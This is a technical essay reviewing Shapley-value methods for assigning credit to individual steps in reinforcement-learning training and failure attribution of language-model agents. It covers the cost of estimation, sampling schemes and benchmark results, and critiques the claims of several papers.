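$$r_{\pi}^{\phi}(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_t\mid S_t=s,\;X_t=x\big]$$

where the average is over trajectories of the current policy π that reach s and take x there. What the agent later does in one particular run can't change this reward. Their Theorem 3.7 states that the decision problem with these rewards has the same optimal policies as the original one.

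Averaging alone wouldn't fix the query example. With the coalition values used above, running a prepared query gets −0.1 every time, so its average is also −0.1. Li and colleagues' procedure gets the sign right because it redraws missing actions from the current policy and lets later actions change in response.

Suppose the agent prepares with probability p and, after preparing, runs the query with probability q. In a recorded trajectory with both actions, the return is 0.4. Redrawing only the run lowers the average return to 0.4q, a loss of 0.4(1−q). If the procedure has already redrawn the preparation, redrawing the run matters only when the agent prepares again. Otherwise the state has changed, and the agent makes a new choice about running anyway. The extra loss is then 0.4p(1−q). The credit for running is the average of the two losses:

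$$\phi_{\mathrm{run}}=0.2\,(1+p)(1-q)$$

Stopping after preparing gets −0.2(1+p)q by the same calculation, so training favours running, as it should. But the correct advantages, measured from the average return after preparing, are 0.4(1−q) for running and −0.4q for stopping. The credits are (1+p)/2 times these values, so they are too small by up to half.

The theorem's proof is narrower than its statement. According to the supporting lemma, multiplying each action's own credit by the gradient of its log-probability gives the correct average update, but the proof multiplies every action's gradient by the sum of all credits. In the example, the update for running based on its own credit has the correct average size only if the agent always prepares.

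The theorem also depends on several conditions:

- The credits must not be discounted, because the return they divide already includes any discounting.
- Chance events must be independent for different states and actions. Li and colleagues point out that any decision process has a representation in which this is true.
- The trainer must hold the baseline policy fixed while calculating an update. The credits sum to the recorded return minus the return when every action comes from the baseline. If the baseline always equals the current policy, the average difference is zero for every policy, so it can't single out the best one. The proof works if the trainer treats the baseline as a constant during each update, much as GRPO treats the average reward of a group.

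For text, the credits shrink with position. By the earlier formula, segment t receives the sum of gₖ/k over all k from t onwards, where gₖ is the prefix gain of segment k. Under the current policy, later gains average zero, because continuations that do better than expected balance those that do worse. The average credit is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_t\mid s_t,x_t]=\frac{g_t}{t}$$

and the average reward-to-go is the same. A step thus has the right sign but only 1/t of the right size, so the hundredth segment gets 1% of its proper weight. If a policy had separate settings for every state, this would mostly slow down the learning of later steps. But a language model uses the same parameters for early and late steps, so the shrinkage can also change the compromise between them. Multiplying the credit by t would restore its average size, but would also multiply the noise from later segments.

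### What finer credit can improve

Ordinary training with uniform credit doesn't have these biases. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, ask how a reward for the final answer alone can teach a model better ways of reasoning. They consider tasks that end in success or failure, where the next state is simply the text so far plus the new token. The correct policy gradient is then

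$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Delta p_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where Δpₜ is the change in the chance of success after token t. This is the token's prefix gain under the current policy.

GRPO never calculates these gains, but Pang and Wang show that, for large groups, its average update is approximately this gradient divided by √(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. The divisor is 0.5 when p is 1/2 and about 0.43 when p is 1/4. Because it is the same for every step in a prompt's trajectories, it changes the prompt's weight without changing the balance between steps.

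Judging each step by the whole return works because trajectories that contain a helpful step succeed more often than others that reach the same point. The helpful step therefore gets a positive advantage more often, while the credit for filler steps averages out. In the query example, judging both actions this way correctly favours running the query after preparing.

If the goal is to maximise the outcome reward, finer credit can reduce the variance of the update, so that the trainer needs fewer trajectories, but it can't make the average update more accurate. Suppose a model succeeds half the time and one of its steps has no effect. With uniform credit, that step gets +0.5 or −0.5 in each trajectory, and its average over 100 trajectories has a standard error of 0.05. This is as large as the true effect of a step that raises the chance of success by five percentage points. An exact prefix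 gain would give the step with no effect zero credit in every trajectory.

Li and colleagues describe two ways their credits can reduce variance. If only a few actions affect the outcome, the others get zero credit and add no noise. With 3 relevant actions out of 100 and little correlation between their updates, the variance could fall to about 3% of its original level. The credits can also cancel luck unrelated to the action. In one of their examples, a coin flip adds 0 or 100 to the return and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. Measuring the action's effect from separate attempts would take about 20,000 tries of each action for a standard error of 0.5. Comparing both actions under the same coin flip gives the exact difference of 1 with one try of each.

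Both benefits are weaker for text. As in the refund example, a harmless opening gets credit from later chance events instead of zero. When a model solves a problem without tools, all the randomness comes from its own choice of tokens, so there is none from outside to cancel. Li and colleagues expect little speedup in learning in deterministic environments. Agents that use unpredictable tools could benefit more if a simulator can reproduce the tools' recorded replies.

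A trainer might still accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Suppose, for illustration, that uniform credit for a step has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a Shapley-based credit has a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With one trajectory, the typical error is 0.5 for uniform credit and about 0.14 for the Shapley-based credit. Averaging more trajectories reduces the noise but not the bias, so the two are equally accurate at 24 trajectories and uniform credit is better beyond that. A biased division is therefore most useful when the trainer can generate only a few trajectories per update, although calculating Shapley values also takes extra computation.

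## What estimation costs and how accurate it is

A trajectory of n segments has 2ⁿ coalitions, so each extra segment doubles the work of computing exact Shapley values. Each coalition requires one call if a reward model scores partial text, and at least one complete run if the coalition value is an agent's success rate. *SkillShapley*, which credits the steps of written procedures for agents, computed exact values for three procedures of 9, 10 and 11 steps. It tested 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions of them, each on three tasks, so crediting 30 steps took 10,752 agent runs. Runs with fewer steps don't reliably use fewer tokens either. For one of the procedures, token use depended only weakly on how many steps remained.

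### Sampling orders at random

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Shah uses this method and credits it to Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009):

1. Shuffle the segments into a random order.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the segments one at a time in that order, scoring the coalition after each addition.
3. Credit each segment with the change in score when it joins.
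4. Repeat with new orders and average each segment's credits.

The estimate is correct on average, no matter how few orders one draws. If one scores the empty and complete coalitions only once, the credits in each order add up to exactly v(N) − v(∅), so even a rough estimate satisfies efficiency.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent random quantities is likely to stray. For one segment and m sampled orders,

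$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

where r is the width of the range in which marginal contributions can fall. If they lie between −1 and 1, r is 2, and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 738 orders. With ten segments, each order passes through nine intermediate coalitions, which makes about 6,600 evaluations. Exact enumeration takes only 1,024 if the scorer always gives the same text the same score. (Most of the 6,600 are repeats. With stored scores, the sampler would evaluate about 1,000 different coalitions, which is nearly all of them.)

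By this bound, enumeration needs fewer evaluations for up to 13 segments, and sampling needs fewer for 14 or more. The number of sampled orders doesn't depend on the number of segments, so sampling needs about 73,000 evaluations for 100 segments, while enumeration would need about 10³⁰. There is little reason to sample when the trajectory is short and the scorer is deterministic.

An error of 0.1 is large in a long trajectory. If 100 segments share a reward of 1, the average share is only 0.01. Reducing the error even to the size of the average share takes 100 times as many orders, or about 7.3 million evaluations.

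In practice, sampling usually needs fewer orders than Hoeffding's inequality implies, because the inequality covers the worst case. If contributions can't be negative, the range halves and 185 orders are enough. If a segment's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 35 orders give the same accuracy.

Training can also tolerate more noise than explanation can. Finding the cause of one failure requires accurate values for that run, but training averages updates over many trajectories, so unbiased errors partly cancel. A single random order per trajectory could therefore be enough, and it requires no more evaluations than prefix gains, which use one fixed order.

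### When the scores are random too

An agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a coalition's value is its probability of success, which we have to estimate. With ten segments, there are 1,024 coalitions. If each succeeds about half the time and we run each one once, every Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.11, even though the calculation includes every coalition.

About 86% of that variance comes from four coalitions per segment: the empty one, the segment alone, everything except the segment, and the complete trajectory. This is because each has a weight of 1/10 in the formula, while no other coalition has more than 1/90. Across all ten segments, there are 22 such coalitions. Running each of them 25 times instead of once adds 528 runs and reduces the standard error to about 0.045.

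Random scores also make it risky to reuse results, so Shah's tool runs a coalition again each time an order reaches it. If it stored an estimate of 0.6 for a coalition whose true failure rate is 0.5, the same error would return in every order that passed through that coalition. The credits would then agree more closely than they should, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. Avoiding reuse requires many more runs. With 20 steps, 100 orders and 10 rollouts per coalition, dividing the blame for one failure takes 19,000 runs, so the tool calculates Shapley values only on request and stops at a fixed budget.

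*SkillShapley* stores every score. It runs the model at temperature 0 and treats the results as fixed, but hosted models can vary even at that setting, as Shah points out. Its exact Shapley values may therefore contain some noise. In the worst case, where every run is a coin flip, the standard error for the nine-step procedure would be about 0.07, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1155 for the paper's example of a high-value step in that procedure.

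### Getting more from each evaluation

Shah pairs each random order with its reverse, which can help, as the word problem shows. Segments 1, 2 and 3 add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 in the order 1, 2, 3, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in the reverse order. The averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, exactly the Shapley values. When two segments have a joint effect, the one added second gets all of it. Reversing the order changes which one is second, so each averages half.

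Pairing an order with its reverse helps less when a joint effect involves more steps. In a proof with 20 necessary steps, it reduces the variance by only about 5% compared with two independent orders. Sometimes it doesn't help at all. If an agent derives an answer three times and succeeds when any two derivations are present, the second derivation to join gets all the credit. That derivation is also second in the reverse order, so the reverse adds no information.

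Sampling separately by coalition size deals with both cases. The Shapley value gives every size equal weight:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\big|\;|S|=k,\ i\notin S\big]$$

One way to estimate a step's Shapley value is to estimate its average contribution for each possible number of other steps present, then average those estimates. In a 20-step proof that needs every step, a step adds 1 when the other 19 are present and nothing otherwise, so one sample for each number gives its exact share of 0.05. Sampling 100 random orders instead would leave a standard error of about 0.02. The advantage over random orders is smaller when a step's contribution depends heavily on which other steps are present, as it does when a few steps matter and the rest are filler.

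Another way to reduce computation is to stop evaluating an order once the coalition's score is close to that of the complete trajectory, and to assume that the remaining segments add nothing. This is reasonable when there are thousands of similar players, such as training examples, but Shah rejects it because it can skip a late step that decides the outcome. For example, a model might derive the right answer, make an error that lowers its chance of success from 1 to 0.4, and then correct the error. In the recorded order, the score reaches its final level after the derivation, so stopping there gives the error and the correction zero credit instead of −0.6 and +0.6.

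KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for explaining predictions, turns the problem into a regression. It gives each segment a number and chooses the numbers so that their sum over any coalition comes as close as possible to that coalition's value above v(∅). The fit minimises the squared errors, with a weight for each coalition of

$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and complete coalitions, so the fit has to match those two exactly. The fitted numbers are the Shapley values if all the other coalitions are included, and estimates of them if only a sample is. Every coalition in the sample affects the estimated credit of every segment. The estimates still add up to the right total because the fit matches the empty and complete coalitions exactly.

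### Using fewer kinds of coalition

Instead of approximating the Shapley value by sampling, one can choose a different division that needs fewer coalitions, such as the Owen value, which requires grouping the players in advance. It averages over only those orders in which the members of each group join consecutively, so when a player joins, every other group is either entirely present or entirely absent.

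Suppose an answer needs steps A, B and C, and A consists of two necessary sentences. Counting each of those sentences as a separate player raises A's total from 1/3 to 1/2. If the two sentences are grouped, the Owen value gives A 1/3 however many sentences it has. The Owen value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but symmetry holds only between players in the same group and between whole groups. Each sentence of A therefore gets 1/6 while B gets 1/3, although all of them are equally necessary.

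Cao and colleagues use Owen values in SCAR, with groups inside groups. A parsing heuristic arranges the text units in a tree, and the SHAP software package calculates the values. In a balanced tree with 16 units, each unit has four blocks beside it, one at each level. These can be present or absent in 16 combinations, compared with 32,768 for the 15 other units separately. Sixteen units with 16 combinations each make 256, so the cost grows with the square of the number of units, as Cao and colleagues state. (Even so, with tokens as players SCAR earned less reward per GPU hour than a cheaper method that divides the reward by the reward model's attention weights. With phrases it earned more.)

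The quadratic growth in computation depends on the tree being balanced. If each branch splits off one unit, the deepest units have 15 blocks beside them, and computing the credit for each again involves 32,768 combinations. The shape of the tree also changes the credit. Four necessary phrases get 1/4 each in a balanced tree, but 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in a tree that splits them off one at a time. SCAR's rewards still add up to the right total because efficiency holds, but the argument that only one fair division exists no longer applies to them.

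In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) restrict the coalitions further. They train models to write product-search queries, and they score each coalition of phrases by how well a search system performs when given only those phrases. They use only unbroken runs of neighbouring phrases, partly because a query with gaps may be incoherent. A ten-phrase query has 55 such runs. Real queries averaged about eight phrases. For these, they counted 39.6 evaluations per query with runs of up to eight phrases, compared with 90.4 in a simulation of SCAR's scheme. Each evaluation took about 4 milliseconds, and the calculation added about 6% to the time spent generating responses. They note that a slower scorer, such as a language-model judge, would add more time.

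Nath and colleagues average a phrase's contributions over every run of adjacent phrases it can extend, including the empty one, with equal weight. They call the result an Owen value, but it isn't one in the usual sense. Contrary to their claim, the values don't always add up to the full reward. If a reward of 1 requires all three phrases of a text, the first phrase can join nothing, the second phrase, or the second and third together. Only the last case earns the reward, so the first phrase gets 1/3, and so does the third by the same reasoning. The middle phrase can join nothing, the first phrase or the third, but never both, so it gets 0 and the total is only 2/3.

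The method then rescales the values, which restores the total, but the middle phrase still has a value of zero. Rescaling divides by the sum of the values, so it can inflate them when that sum is close to zero. For example, raw values of 0.5 and −0.4 sum to 0.1, so they become 5 and −4.

In 1977 Roger Myerson introduced a value for players who can cooperate only through a network of links. It uses the same 55 coalition values and does keep the total. If the segments form a line, a coalition with gaps is worth the sum of what each of its separate runs achieves alone, measured from v(∅). The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this altered game. Three necessary segments get 1/3 each. In the word problem, the Myerson values equal the ordinary Shapley values, because the only coalition with a gap consists of the equation and the check, which have no joint effect.

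But the Myerson value can reward filler. Suppose an answer needs the first and third of three segments, and the second is irrelevant. Without the second, the other two are scored separately and neither is enough alone, so the filler gets 1/3 of the credit for connecting them.

| Division | Coalition values needed | All three segments necessary | Only first and third necessary | Axioms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
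| Shapley | 2ⁿ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½, 0, ½ | all four |
| Owen, first two grouped | about n² for a balanced tree of groups | ¼, ¼, ½ | ½, 0, ½ | efficiency, null player, additivity; symmetry in part |
| Average over runs | n(n+1)/2 | ⅓, 0, ⅓ | ⅓, 0, ⅓ | null player, additivity |
| Myerson, on a line | n(n+1)/2 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | efficiency, additivity |

The last two rows give the same answer in both cases, as would any other rule based only on unbroken runs of segments. The cases differ only in the value of the first and third segments without the second, and such a rule doesn't use that coalition. This may matter little for short search queries, where neighbouring words tend to belong together. But in a long solution, an early definition and a late calculation can depend on each other even when pages of irrelevant text separate them.

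### An adaptive sampler

*SkillShapley* keeps the Shapley value as its target and tries to choose coalitions that provide the most information. Two versions of a procedure that differ by one step give one marginal contribution for that step. Running a new version can therefore produce several comparisons at once, if enough of its neighbours already have scores. The sampler, called BAES, sorts the comparisons by step and coalition size, which makes 100 categories for a ten-step procedure. It rates the uncertainty of each category as

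$$a=\frac{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\epsilon}}{\sqrt{m+1}}$$

where m is the number of comparisons so far, σ̂² is their variance and ε is a small constant. The rating is high when the comparisons disagree or are few. BAES then works in two stages:

1. It runs the empty procedure, the complete one, each step alone, and each version with one step missing. For ten steps that makes 22 versions.
2. It adds up to three versions at a time, choosing ones that inform the most uncertain categories and have many scored neighbours. This first stage ends when the ranking of the categories settles, or after 40% of the budget.
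3. In the second stage it adds one version at a time, always the one with the highest total uncertainty over its scored neighbours. Neighbours with low scores count up to four times as much.
4. At the end it averages the comparisons in each category, and then averages each step's categories over all sizes. An empty category gets the average of the other steps at the same size.

The first stage prevents a few early chance results from determining where all later runs go. In a ten-step trial, it produced 206 comparisons from 99 versions, while random orders produced 130, including 15 duplicates, from the same number of versions.

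The paper compares BAES with exact values at budgets of up to 3n² versions, which is 243, 300 and 363 for the three procedures, or about 47%, 29% and 18% of all versions. It also tests random orders, two more refined forms of random sampling, and a shortcut that ignores large coalitions. At small budgets, BAES had a lower error than any of these methods given the same budget. The paper plots the errors as curves without stating their size, so it supports the ranking of the methods more than any particular accuracy.

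The comparison covers only the three procedures with exact values, so it is also unclear how well the sampler would do on longer ones. Some of the sampler's settings don't change with the number of steps. For example, it can stop early only after it has filled 85 categories, but a nine-step procedure has only 81, so there it always uses its whole budget.

The paper describes the estimates as biased at limited budgets and suitable mainly for recovering a ranking. The bias arises because BAES deliberately chooses informative versions. Suppose that, at some coalition size, a step adds 1 in a tenth of the possible situations and nothing in the rest. Its true average is 0.1, but if half of the sampled comparisons come from the situations where it adds 1, the estimate is 0.5. Dividing each sampled value by its probability of being chosen normally corrects for uneven sampling, but BAES always picks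 the highest-rated version, so there are no such probabilities.

This is a reasonable compromise for deciding which steps to delete, but it is less suitable for setting rewards. A trainer needs the size of each share as well as its rank, and a bias that is consistently in one direction doesn't average out over many trajectories.

### Crediting every step from one coalition

Li and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing coalitions at random from known probabilities. They rewrite the Shapley value as a weighted sum over all masks z, where a 1 marks a step that they replace and f(z) is the return lost as a result:

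$$\phi_t=\sum_z\kappa_t(z)f(z),\qquad \kappa_t(z)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|z|-1}} & z_t=1\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|z|}} & z_t=0\end{cases}$$

Here T is the number of steps and |z| is the number replaced. Every mask appears in the formula for every step, so one simulated run can update all T values. Estimating each step separately would take T times as many simulations. If the replacements lower the return, the replaced steps gain credit and the others lose some. The estimate for step t is the average of κₜ(z)f(z)/Q(z) over M sampled masks, where Q(z) is the probability of drawing z.

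The choice of Q matters a lot. Deciding each step by a coin flip almost never produces the very small and very large coalitions that have the highest weights. Li and colleagues prove that, when one knows only a limit on the size of the returns, the best probability for a coalition of size k is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k(T-k)}}$$

for k below T, and to 1/T when every step is replaced. With ten steps, this selects a single step about 14% of the time and five steps about 9% of the time, while coin flips would do so about 1% and 25% of the time. Li and colleagues also pair each mask with its opposite. The two weights for a step are then equal and opposite, so a step gains credit if replacing its half of the pair does more damage than replacing the other half.

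The estimate takes little computation but is very noisy. Because of the weights, the credits from any mask add up to zero unless the mask replaces every step. With ten steps and one sampled mask, they add up to zero about 96% of the time and to about 23 times the correct total otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but a single one is far from an efficient division of the reward. One could fix this by always simulating the mask that replaces every step and sampling only the others.

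A learned value network can reduce the noise by predicting how each simulated run will end. This biases the estimate by up to about twice the network's largest error, and training again requires the kind of network that GRPO made unnecessary.

Li and colleagues used 4,096 masks to calculate the DoorKey values. In one of their training tasks, they used only one mask per trajectory, which doubled the number of environment steps per attempt. In another, where an agent had to choose correctly at every step of a chain, they used 16 masks. Their method needed fewer attempts than the alternatives to learn, but not fewer simulated steps in total. The estimates also became noisier as the chain grew, because replacing many steps nearly always broke it, as it would a long proof. If a policy chooses correctly half the time, replacing ten steps leaves the chain intact in about one of 1,000 simulations.

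For text, this procedure can skip sampling coalitions, because the earlier formula computes the values from the prefix gains alone. With 20 segments, a trainer estimates 21 success rates instead of sampling from more than a million coalitions. However, those rates already give the prefix gains, which the trainer could use directly as rewards.

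## Tests in which the true causes are known

An accurate estimate of a Shapley value is useful only if the value identifies the right steps. Better training results don't prove that it does, because a model can improve for other reasons. A more direct check is to apply the method to runs whose causes are already clear, either because someone built them in or because people studied the run and agreed on where it went wrong.

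### Planted causes

Shah tested the replay tool for failed agent runs on two simulated runs of three steps each. In one, the middle step decided the outcome. Redrawing one step at a time identified that step, and redrawing the step after it made no significant difference.

In the other, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the remaining step has no effect. The exact total to divide is 0.91, which Shah writes as 1 − q². So q is 0.3, the probability that each of the two steps goes wrong in a fresh attempt, and a completely fresh run fails 9% of the time. Holding one of the recorded mistakes fixed raises the failure rate to 30%, and holding both raises it to 100%. Whichever mistake is held fixed first adds 0.21 and the other adds 0.70, so each has an exact Shapley value of 0.455, the average of the two.

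| Step | Exact Shapley value | Estimate by Shah | Effect of redrawing the step and everything after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake | 0.455 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Second mistake | 0.455 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Bystander | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 0.91 | 0.909 | 1.61 |

(The last column is a calculation from q. The paper says only that the single-step effects exceed the true total.)

Single-step redrawing over-counts because redrawing the first mistake also redraws the second. Redrawing the first lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91, which already equals the total. Redrawing only the second lowers the failure rate to 30%, which adds another 0.70. The tool's rule assigns blame to the latest step whose redrawing still changes the outcome, so it would blame only the second mistake, although the run would not have failed without both. The Shapley estimates correctly divide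 the blame almost equally.

The close match between 0.909 and 0.91 shows only that about 9% of fresh runs failed, because sampled credits always add up to the measured total. The individual values test how accurate the sampled credits are, and they are within about 0.02 of the exact ones.

Shah presents these small tests as regression tests for the software, and they show that it computes what it should in a simple case. The paper doesn't give the number of rollouts behind the estimates, and it reports Shapley values only for the run with two independent mistakes. The harder case is a step that follows mechanically from an earlier decision, like the refund call, which received half of the blame under the same coalition rule. Tests with three simulated steps also can't show how well the method would work on a real agent whose every step depends on a long text.

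### Deserved and lucky success

Li and colleagues use a task called SkillLuck to test whether credit assignment can distinguish a deserved success from a lucky one. The agent's first action sends it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip sets the reward to 1 or 0, whatever the agent does next. The actions between the first and the last don't affect the reward on either branch.

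A good method should give the final action credit on the skill branch and none on the luck branch. It should also give the first action more credit when that action leads to a skilled success. Li and colleagues find that only their counterfactual Shapley values do both. The ordinary advantage gives the final action no credit on the luck branch, but it does not give the first action more credit on the skill branch.

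The values are easy to calculate for an agent that still acts at random. After a success on the skill branch, redrawing only the first action keeps the agent on that branch half the time, with its recorded success. The other half of the time, the agent goes to the coin flip, so the average reward falls from 1 to 0.75. Redrawing only the final action, or both actions, lowers the average to 0.5. The first action therefore gets 0.125 and the final action 0.375.

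Suppose the coin flip happens as soon as the agent enters the luck branch. The final action then gets no credit, and the first action gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which averages to zero. So the method favours the skill branch only on average over the coin flips. After a single lucky win, it gives the first action twice as much credit as after a skilled win.

### Training on the same tasks

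The training version of SkillLuck has 100 steps. It is hard because an untrained agent succeeds half the time on either of the two branches. The skill branch becomes better only once the agent has learned the final action, and the agent chooses its branch almost 100 steps before that action. Li and colleagues also add random noise to every reward.

Their algorithm, φ-PPO, is PPO with the Shapley credits as rewards. It also has a replay buffer that favours stretches of past attempts with large credits. They compare it with ordinary PPO, with REINFORCE (the simplest policy-gradient method) and with eight methods designed for credit assignment:

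- Four hindsight methods, two versions of HCA and the related H-DICE and COCOA, ask how strongly an action is linked to a later state or reward.
- CCA compares the return with what one would expect given a learned summary of later events.
- QCA compares actions at the same estimated level of luck.
- RUDDER and Synthetic Returns train networks to predict the return or an action's contribution to it.

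A run counts as a success if, for 200 attempts in a row, the agent chooses the best action with probability above 0.9 wherever the choice matters.

Without noise, several other methods did at least as well as φ-PPO. HCA failed because both branches end in the same final state, so that state doesn't show which branch the agent took. When the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did better than every other method, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. Each condition had 50 runs, and Li and colleagues plot the success rates without stating the numbers.

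φ-PPO needed at least four times fewer attempts than the rivals. Its one altered rerun per attempt doubles the environment steps, so the saving in steps is at least a factor of two. However, the averages count each failed run as the full budget of 3,000 attempts, so they mix speed with reliability.

A simpler task, called Fork, also has 100 steps, but only the first matters in its default version. The right first action raises the average final reward by 1, while the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 10. Over 100 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of 100 before discounting.

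| Method | Successful runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| φ-PPO | 100% |
| REINFORCE | about 58% |
| PPO | about 5% |

REINFORCE's 58% is little better than chance. There are only two actions, and Li and colleagues explain that with this much noise the policy drifts at random, so it ends up at the right action about half the time. PPO limits the size of each update, and with such noisy advantages that limit kept it from making useful progress. φ-PPO succeeds because most of the noise cancels between a run and its altered rerun. This is strong evidence for comparing runs with the same randomness, but weaker evidence for Shapley values, because only one action matters and there is almost no credit to divide.

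### Learning from one success

In Combinatorial Lock, every step matters because the agent must choose the correct action 5 to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1. At any point it can instead take a shortcut that ends the attempt with about half that reward. An agent acting at random would complete the 25-step lock about once in 33 million attempts, so Li and colleagues put one perfect trajectory in the replay buffer at the start of every run. The test therefore measures how well the agent learns from a success it has been given.

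φ-PPO with its replay buffer was the only method that still learned chains longer than 10 steps. Every rival had collapsed by 15 steps. The number of attempts that φ-PPO needed stayed roughly constant as the chain grew, though its success rate fell on the longest chains. Its 16 altered reruns per attempt cancelled its advantage in total simulation.

The ablations show that φ-PPO's success came from combining Shapley credits with prioritised replay. When Li and colleagues removed the prioritised replay, the one perfect trajectory got lost among the failures and φ-PPO no longer scaled. Adding prioritised replay to ordinary PPO didn't help.

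They attribute this to Shapley credit reaching the first step immediately, while methods that pass value estimates back one step at a time need many attempts to get it there. This is plausible for those methods. But REINFORCE also failed, even though it credits every step of a successful attempt at once, so how fast credit reaches the first step can't be the whole reason.

The experiments leave out the most informative comparison for judging Shapley values. φ-PPO restarts the environment from recorded states, and none of the methods it is compared with do. A fairer baseline would use the same reruns, with the same recorded randomness, to calculate leave-one-out scores or prefix gains. If that baseline learned as well as φ-PPO, the benefit would come from the reruns and not from averaging over coalitions. SkillLuck and Fork have so few important actions that the simpler scores might well be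 enough. The Lock would better test how to share credit because it has a long chain of necessary steps.

These tasks also make it easy to return to a recorded state. A language model almost never returns to one, so recorded luck would help it less.

### Deleting instructions

*SkillShapley* uses a real language-model agent, but its players are blocks of written instructions, not the agent's steps. This makes it much easier to define what removing a player means. A manual with one paragraph missing is still a normal manual, and the agent starts afresh with it, so no later step depends on the missing text. The results measure the value of instructions and are only indirect evidence about the credit for actions.

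The three tasks are filling in an offer letter (10 blocks), repairing a factory schedule (9 blocks) and turning a dialogue script into a graph (11 blocks). On all three, deleting the blocks with the highest exact Shapley values first made success fall fastest. The rival rankings included leave-one-out scores, each block's score on its own, the least core (another method from game theory for dividing an outcome) and a random order.

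The test's design favours that result. After each deletion, the paper averages the success of every possible version of the manual without the deleted blocks, including versions that lack most of the other blocks too. It doesn't measure the complete manual with only the deleted blocks removed. For the first deletion, this average equals the average over all versions minus half of the block's Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. This gives an advantage to rankings that average over coalitions. Someone shortening a working manual would start from the complete version, where the leave-one-out score is by definition the drop in success from the first deletion.

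The rankings were also based on very different amounts of data. For the offer-letter manual, which has 10 blocks, exact Shapley values took 3,072 agent runs and leave-one-out scores took 33. *SkillShapley* tests each version of a manual on three problems, so a version's success rate can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. A block's leave-one-out score is the full manual's success rate minus the rate without that block, so the 10 blocks share at most four different scores. *SkillShapley* counts the resulting ties against leave-one-out, but more test problems would break many of them. 3,072 runs would be enough to test each of the 11 versions that leave-one-out needs on about 279 problems.

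According to the paper, the most valuable kind of block connects a condition to a decision. In the scheduling task, the instruction to consider other machines when keeping the original one would delay a job too much has a Shapley value of 0.1155. At the low end, a sentence about why Word splits up placeholder text has a value of −0.0194. Background facts plausibly matter less than decision rules, but the negative value could easily be noise, since the standard error for a 10-block manual would be about 0.06 if every run were a coin flip.

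### If the effects are additive

*SkillShapley* says in its abstract that the interactions between blocks are "largely additive rather than synergistic". If this is true, it undermines the case for using Shapley values here. When effects are purely additive, a block adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value equals both its leave-one-out score and its effect on its own. For a 10-block manual, testing the full version and the ten versions with one block removed would then give the same values as testing all 1,024 combinations.

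One could still average over more versions to reduce noise, but this doesn't require Shapley values either. Fitting one number per block to 100 randomly chosen versions would give each number a standard error of about 0.06 in the worst case, about the same as testing all 1,024 versions and calculating the Shapley values exactly. (The exact calculation does so poorly because a few coalitions carry most of the weight.)

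It is hard to tell how additive the effects are. The paper doesn't report a measurement, although it has all the coalition values needed to calculate the joint effects. It does describe sharp drops in performance when certain blocks are missing and large regions where adding more blocks changes nothing, neither of which would happen if the effects were purely additive. Pass-or-fail scoring could explain why there are signs of both additive and non-additive effects. Each block might add a little to the quality of the work, while the score changes only when the quality crosses the pass mark.

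The steps of a solution may not be additive even if instructions are, because a calculation usually needs the equation that came before it, while separate pieces of advice can each help without the others. The paper warns that in tightly coupled workflows, a large Shapley value for a step may show only that the process breaks without it.

### Failures labelled by people

Who&When is a benchmark of 184 real failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. One part of the benchmark contains runs of 5 to 10 steps from automatically generated systems, and the other contains runs of 5 to 130 steps from hand-built systems.

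*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from patterns in data. The method builds a graph of which outputs each agent used, and estimates a Shapley value for each agent rather than each step. It multiplies this value by how much the outcome would have improved if that agent had worked properly, and attributes the failure to the agent with the highest product. A separate module then ranks the steps using features such as their complexity and timing, so the Shapley values affect the choice of step only indirectly.

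The comparison is with GPT-4o acting as a judge, which reads the log and names a culprit. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built systems | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Judge, whole log at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Judge, step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
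| Judge, binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 |

The method is clearly better than the baselines at finding the step, although it still misses about four out of five in the hand-built systems. It is no better overall at finding the agent, the task that uses Shapley values most directly. The judge that reads the whole log found the agent more often in generated systems (54.3% against 48.5%), although Ma and colleagues write that their method beats every baseline on all measures.

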